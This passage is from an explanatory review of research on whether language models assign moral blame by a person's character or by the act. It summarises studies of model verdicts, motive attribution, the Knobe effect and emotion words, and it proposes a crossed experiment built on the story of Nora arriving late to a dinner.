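Another approach is to add the missing combinations. A researcher could write a second version of each of the 200 stories, adding or removing "rude" and changing nothing else. Among the resulting 400 stories, the word appears in half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. If verdicts follow the act, a model that uses only the word will score 50 percent, the same as guessing, and will have to learn about the act to improve.

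If the researcher copies the verdict for each new version from the original story, the model learns that the word should make no difference, which is a moral decision by the researcher. If new readers judge each version, the verdicts include whatever effect the word really has on them. With the percentages above, readers would blame the person in (95 + 25)/2 = 60 percent of cases when "rude" appears and (75 + 5)/2 = 40 percent when it doesn't. Even a model that read only the word would then learn the correct difference of 20 percentage points.

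None of the datasets described here contains such pairs for traits. Moral Stories comes close in one respect, because the same person does both acts in the same situation. That prevents a model from using the person to predict the label, but it can't teach the model how to judge two different people who do the same thing. The pairs in its test for similar wording also differ in much more than one feature, since turning one act into the other would still mean changing nearly half the text on average.

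There is some evidence that varying the details of an act improves learning in general. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of Delphi on plain acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts with added details, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was 89.7 percent accurate and the other 87.1 percent, although the mixture had only a seventh as many examples. These accuracies are for ordinary test items, so they are at most a hint that a model trained on such variations would resist shortcuts.

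### Separate labels for separate judgments

When a whole story carries only one verdict, a model has to infer what the reader was reacting to. Separate questions would be more informative. In Nora's case, one group of readers could rate the lateness from a neutral description, and other groups could judge her intention, her character and how much blame she deserves.

Social Chemistry 101 is a partial example, with separate labels for properties such as legality and social pressure. Forbes and colleagues trained models to write rules with particular labels, then had people check whether the rules matched those labels. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1 depending on the label, so the models learned some distinctions well and others hardly at all.

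*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and separates ten kinds of response to a story, including what readers think of the characters, why they think something happened, what moral they draw and whether they support the narrator's position. The researchers applied the scheme to 6,140 stories from social media. In principle, this kind of data suits the question because it separates opinions of a character from explanations of what happened.

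However, the training responses came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, not from people who had read the stories. Human raters found at least 94 percent of the responses plausible and at least 78 percent somewhat or very likely. But a rater can accept that some readers would find Nora selfish even if no actual reader did. A study of character and blame based on these labels would therefore partly measure GPT-4o's assumptions, including any shortcuts it had learned. The scheme also records opinions of characters only as positive, neutral or negative, so it doesn't distinguish a rude person from a dishonest one.

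Separate labels make it easier to detect when a model confuses trait with act, since one can change only the trait and check whether the model's rating of the act changes. Neither project tested whether separate labels also make the confusion less likely.

### Should a model see traits at all?

Removing trait words sometimes discards good evidence. In the earlier example of the woman who left a shop without paying for her ice cream, a dishonest woman got 62 points of blame and an honest one got 26, only because the dishonest woman was more likely to have stolen it. Without the trait in the story, both get 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 points, so the model is too lenient towards the dishonest woman and too harsh towards the honest one.

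Training stories can keep the trait where it is relevant. If a story leaves open why the woman didn't pay, the training data can include her reputation and let it affect the verdict. If the story shows her hiding the ice cream under her coat, the data can include one version that calls her honest and another that calls her dishonest, both with the same verdict. A model could learn from these examples that reputation helps establish what happened but doesn't matter once that is known.

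But whoever builds the dataset has to decide when the facts are settled, and giving both versions the same verdict takes the position that a trait adds no blame of its own. Someone who agrees with Hume would want the dishonest woman to get more blame. It is better for the builder to make that choice openly than to leave it to whichever words happened to occur together.

It also matters where the trait word came from. "She is dishonest" may be a fair summary by someone who has known her for years or an insult from someone who wants to win an argument, and a model can't tell which from the word alone. Replacing it with the conduct behind it, such as "she has left without paying twice this month", would keep the evidence without the narrator's conclusion, though the narrator would still have chosen which of her past acts to mention.

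## Do today's language models blame by character or by act?

It isn't yet possible to say whether a person's traits or the seriousness of the act affects a language model's blame more, because no experiment seems to have varied the two independently. Researchers have come closest by testing how much a sentence about a person's past conduct changes a model's verdict, and the effect is small. Such a sentence, for example "she has left without paying twice this month", gives the model a record of conduct, whereas "she is dishonest" gives it a narrator's opinion.

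### One sentence about the past

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts that appeared on r/AmItheAsshole between January and March 2025. They had one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit each post in eleven ways. Four others then judged every version: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts on average, added cues changed 10.8 percent, and a change of narrative viewpoint changed 24.3 percent. These are some of the separate results:

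| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather | 8.1% |
| The narrator admits a pattern ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") | 12.1% |
| The narrator alleges a pattern in the other person ("They've done this kind of thing before") | 10.6% |
| Friends say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
| Friends say the narrator was right | 9.1% |
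| Retold in the first person without forum language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |

A remark about the weather changes some verdicts because the models don't always repeat their answers. When the researchers ran the same unedited posts three times, GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 3.9 percent of them and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4 percent. The weather remark therefore serves as a baseline. The narrator's admission changed about 4 more verdicts per 100 than the remark did, and the allegation about the other person changed 2.5 more. The admission had about the same effect as disapproving friends.

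The three lines that counted against the narrator (the admission, the disapproving friends and an expression of guilt) mostly worked as expected. Together they moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 601 the other way. Lines meant to help the narrator more often had the opposite effect, moving 1,404 verdicts towards blame and 938 away from it. The allegation about the other person's habits was the most effective of these, but the totals don't show its effect separately.

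The figures may understate the effect because a verdict is a coarse measure. In a clear case, an admission could make a model judge the narrator much more harshly without changing its verdict. Across all the edits, 9 percent of verdicts that blamed only the other person changed, compared with 54 percent of those that blamed nobody.

It is also unclear what the models were reacting to. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that these lines add evidence as well as rhetoric, so a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to new information. If Nora has been ninety minutes late before, she knows how it affects a dinner, and she deserves more blame this time whatever anyone concludes about her character. A model's verdict might also include blame for the earlier dinners, which was the objection to Alicke and Zell's experiment on unlikeable people.

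Some edits did more than add a pattern of behavior. The editing model had instructions to replace any statement that contradicted the new line, such as "This was out of character", so some posts also lost the narrator's excuse. In one post, the new line described a mother-in-law as always "expecting others to foot the bill for her luxuries", which describes a motive and comes close to calling her greedy.

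The experiment keeps the act fixed while changing what the story suggests about the person. But it never makes the act better or worse, so the 4 points can't be compared with the effect of changing the act.

### Asking for a verdict

Retelling the story changed many more verdicts than adding either line about the past. For the first-person version, the editing model removed the forum's slang and ended the post with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The judging models then decided whether the narrator was "in the wrong" instead of "the asshole". The 21 percent of verdicts that changed may not reflect a shift from judging a person to judging an act, because the original instructions already defined YTA as meaning that the narrator is at fault, and the rewriting changed the whole story as well as the question. The new verdicts more often blamed both sides or neither, but that doesn't show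 that the models had been judging character before.

Models blame narrators much less when nobody asks for a verdict. In a smaller sample, balanced across verdicts, the models put the narrator alone at fault in 38 percent of cases when they had to choose a label, but in only 9 percent when they received just the post, with no instructions. Most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel don't supply a list of labels, so an effect of character on forced verdicts might not appear in ordinary advice.

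A narrator's manner may also affect a model's advice without changing its verdict. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by having simulated users tell forum stories in a neutral, conceding or defensive style. They report that style may not have changed the final verdict much, but the models gave more reassurance to users who conceded fault and more sympathy to users who defended themselves. The experiment varied only how people talked about the quarrel, not their traits or what they had done, though a reader might take defensiveness as a sign of immaturity.

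### Two acts, one person

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (June 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied people's acts and left out their traits. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first described each person by one act from a list of 229 and repeatedly asked the models which of two people was morally better. From the answers, they calculated a score for each act using the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players from wins and losses. They then described 160 people by two acts each and scored them in the same way.

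The sum of the scores for a person's two acts accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the scores for people. The models knew nothing else about each person, so this result does not show that they judge by act rather than by character. What the researchers call act scores also came from asking which *person* was better. A high score for returning a lost wallet therefore reflects a model's opinion of someone known only for returning a wallet. The 73 percent shows that opinions of people with two known acts follow largely from opinions of people with one.

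The remaining variation includes a consistent preference for extreme virtue. The researchers compared people who had done something heroic and something slightly wrong with people who had done two small good deeds. The first group would include someone who suffers burns rescuing a stranger from a fire but also punches a friend in an argument, and the second someone who returns a wallet and helps a neighbour. The two groups' summed scores were nearly equal, but all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 55 percent of comparisons.

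This resembles the claim by Uhlmann and colleagues that extreme acts and sacrifices reveal the most about character. But if a rescue reveals a lot about someone, that should already have raised its score when the model had no other information about them. The extra 35 points show that the rescue counts for more when it is combined with other information, and the study doesn't explain why. People were less consistent than the models. On five comparisons of this kind, 25 participants agreed with the models' preference 62 percent of the time, and the margin of error included 50 percent.

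To test character against act, the researchers would need to ask which *act* was better or worse as well as which person, as psychologists did with the man who beat his girlfriend and the man who beat her cat.

### The same character, different motives

People can think well of someone's character without thinking that she acted out of kindness. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether models make that distinction. In their scenario, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the study, published in September 2026, five models rated the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of two groups of people. This is how much the ratings changed when the doctor reported the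 fraud instead of staying silent, with the smaller group of 125 people as the comparison:

| | Good character | Wanting to help others | Wanting to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

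Both people and the models rated the doctor who reported the fraud more favorably. People thought she was doing her duty, but they didn't think she was more eager to help others, and they thought she was somewhat more likely to be hostile to a colleague. The models rated her much higher on wanting to help. Their ratings of her character also depended less on whether they rated her as hostile. That difference was statistically significant for four of the five models and just short of the threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

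One explanation is that a model that rates an act favourably also rates everything else about the person favourably. That would make it less likely to rate an act badly and the person well, or the reverse. But the models also gave the top rating very often, which can weaken the measured link between two ratings.

The experimenters varied only what the doctor did. The models rated motive and character together, so the study cannot show that one judgment caused the other. The questions also did not ask about blame. For this subject, the study mainly shows that a model can agree with people about who has good character but disagree about that person's motives, which the character ratings alone would not reveal.

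### Intention without character

Yu, Kong and colleagues (October 2026) asked directly about blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame somebody deserves: none, low, medium or high. Some questions used shortened stories from the forum, and others used stories written for the study. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows there are cleaners inside one and orders a soldier, who also knows, to shell it. The model has to judge all three men.

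The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the expected answer 58 percent of the time. That is a weak result because the researchers kept only the questions on which two psychologists gave the same answer. Among the 23 models that anyone can download, larger ones agreed with the psychologists more often.

The invented stories systematically varied whether people acted on purpose, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it, and had a duty to. These are the main considerations in the path model of blame, and character isn't one of them. The accuracy scores therefore can't show whether models would blame a dishonest soldier more than an honest one.

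The researchers also looked inside five small models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. A language model represents a story as long lists of numbers. They searched these lists for a pattern that distinguished intentional acts from accidents, then strengthened or weakened it just before the model answered. In all five models, strengthening the pattern at certain stages of processing tended to raise blame, and weakening it tended to lower blame. A pattern for duty had the same effect, but one for the ability to prevent the harm rarely had a reliable effect.

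This is better evidence than a correlation between ratings, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the judgment change. The result fits the mental-state account. However, someone who harms others on purpose usually also seems like a bad person, so the pattern for intention may partly be a pattern for bad character. The researchers removed its overlap with the other four considerations, but they could not do the same for character because they had no measure of it.

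Another study suggests that models' judgments of intention already depend on how bad the result is. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. People tend to say that a harmful side effect was intentional but a helpful one wasn't, even when the person responsible cared equally little about both. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (October 2025) tested for it in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 80 short stories. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care.

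The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. The researchers tested versions before and after fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. This table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects than for helpful ones:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
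| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment with 22 people, the difference was 3.15. Fine-tuning evidently strengthened the tendency, which became almost twice as strong in the largest Gemma model as in people. It is less certain that fine-tuning created the tendency. A model that has only learned to continue text may not answer a rating question sensibly, and most of the ratings before fine-tuning were near the middle of the scale for both kinds of story. The models might already have associated harm with intention but been unable to show this in a rating.

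The stories varied the outcome, which is part of the act, but not Bill's character. Someone who doesn't care whether babies die seems callous, and this might be why a reader calls the babies' deaths intentional. To test this, an experimenter would have to tell the same story about a Bill with a long record of kindness. If the deaths then seemed less intentional, character would be affecting blame through the judgment of intention.

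### Status, misfortune and mood

A few experiments keep the act fixed and change something about the person other than a moral trait. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (March 2026), Liu tested DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5 on legal stories. In one story, either a doctor or a receptionist steals from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year longer in prison. For Gemini and both versions of ChatGPT, the prison terms differed by about three months or less, and not always in the same direction. Claude gave no usable answers. In earlier research, people gave the defendant with the more prestigious job about eight months longer.

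Prestige differs from good character, and in these cases it also changes the act. Patients trust a doctor more than a receptionist, so a doctor who steals from them betrays more trust. The models also ordered a prestigious company to pay 1.5 to 3 times as much for discrimination as an ordinary one, but a judge might do the same because a small fine wouldn't deter a rich company.

Another of Liu's stories better separates character from conduct. Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia does the same thing in both versions, yet all five models rated her moral character higher when the iPad broke, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a 9-point scale. People's ratings rose by about 0.5. The models' ratings of a person's character can therefore change even when her actions don't. Each result comes from one story with ten runs per version, so the sizes are rough.

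*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, April 2026) came closest to changing a single word, by adding an emotion to 4,678 short descriptions of acts from the forum, such as "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the ratings from Qwen-3-8B, the most sensitive model, by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less, and people's ratings showed no such systematic changes.

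This is nearly the test of the object claim proposed for Nora, in which she notices Sam's distress and smiles. If models judged the person when asked about the act, emotions that reflect badly on someone should make the act seem worse. Remorse made acts more acceptable and relief made them less so, which fits. But joy and pride also generally made acts more acceptable, even though taking pleasure in a questionable act usually makes someone seem worse. The models may have been reacting mostly to how pleasant the emotion word was.

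Some of the edits also changed the reason for the act. The template "out of anger", for example, gives a motive, while "feeling anger" describes a mood. Emotions are also temporary, so even the edits that add only a mood don't show what the narrator is usually like.

### A crossed experiment

The missing experiment would pair every act with every trait of the person who does it. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) has a similar design, but it varies the role of the user asking the question instead of the character of the person being judged. It tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the user's role affected ratings of some acts, such as breaking the law, much more than others. If traits work in the same way, an average over all acts would hide large differences between them.

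Nora's dinner could supply one set of stories. She arrives 10, 30 or 90 minutes late without calling. The narrator describes her as rude or untidy, or doesn't describe her character. The story either leaves out the reason for her lateness or says that she knew the time but wanted to finish an episode of a television series. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. Suppose that a model gives these average ratings of blame, from 0 to 100 (the numbers are invented):

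| Reason | Minutes late | No trait | Untidy | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 20 | 21 | 32 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 31 | 42 |
| Left out | 90 | 50 | 51 | 62 |
| Stated | 10 | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| Stated | 30 | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| Stated | 90 | 65 | 66 | 70 |

When the reason is left out, "rude" adds 12 points, more than arriving 30 minutes late instead of 10 (10 points) but less than arriving 90 minutes late (30 points). Testing several levels of lateness lets the experimenter express the trait in minutes. The first 20 extra minutes add 10 points, and the next 60 add 20, or one point for every three minutes. So "rude" has the same effect as 20 + 2 × 3 = 26 extra minutes.

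When the reason Nora was late is stated, "rude" adds only 5 points instead of 12, so the other 7 came from leaving the model to infer the reason. "Untidy" adds 1 point in every row. This pattern would fit the two-channel account, although culpable control is also consistent with a smaller effect in the clearer stories. If "rude" added almost nothing once the reason was stated, the mental-state account would fit better. If "untidy" added as much as "rude", the model would be reacting to any unflattering description.

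The result from a single story could depend on what people associate with dinners, so the experiment would need dozens of stories about fairly mild acts, with separate ratings of each act and trait. The models' training data may also include famous psychology experiments, so the stories should be new.

The word "rude" might raise blame just because it makes the story more negative. The experimenter could check this by adding an unpleasant detail that has nothing to do with conduct. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a November 2026 study of 14 models, uses pairs of pleasant and unpleasant details of this kind, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. If Nora gets more blame when she has just lost a raffle, part of the effect of "rude" is probably a reaction to bad news in general.

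If a model overlooks the difference between two acts, the trait will also look more important than it is. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) replaced "shame" with "shave" in "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the experimenter should check by asking each model what Nora did and why.

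The experimenter should give the model each version in a new conversation, because a model that sees two versions side by side can tell what has changed, as the participants in Nadler's follow-up could. Questions about blame, the wrongness of the act and Nora's character should also go in separate conversations. If a trait changes the answer about wrongness when the reason is already stated, that would support the object claim. The experimenter could measure uncertainty as Samanta and colleagues did, by reading the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer and rotating the order of the options. This method shows small shifts that a single verdict would not show.

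People should read the same stories, one version each, to provide the human comparison. Agreement on the plain versions isn't enough to show that a model responds to the changes as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on moral dilemmas, varying the consequences, the emotional detail and the relationships. Most of the models responded most strongly to consequences, while people responded most strongly to relationships. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs.

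The results would also have to come from current models. The newest ones in these studies include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and existing trends don't show what to expect from them. More capable models were less affected by emotion words in Saim and Jiang's study, but the Knobe effect grew with size in the Gemma models. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports that larger models more often explained success and failure by effort or ability, while smaller ones more often cited luck or task difficulty. A stronger model might therefore interpret the act more accurately and still draw more conclusions about the person.
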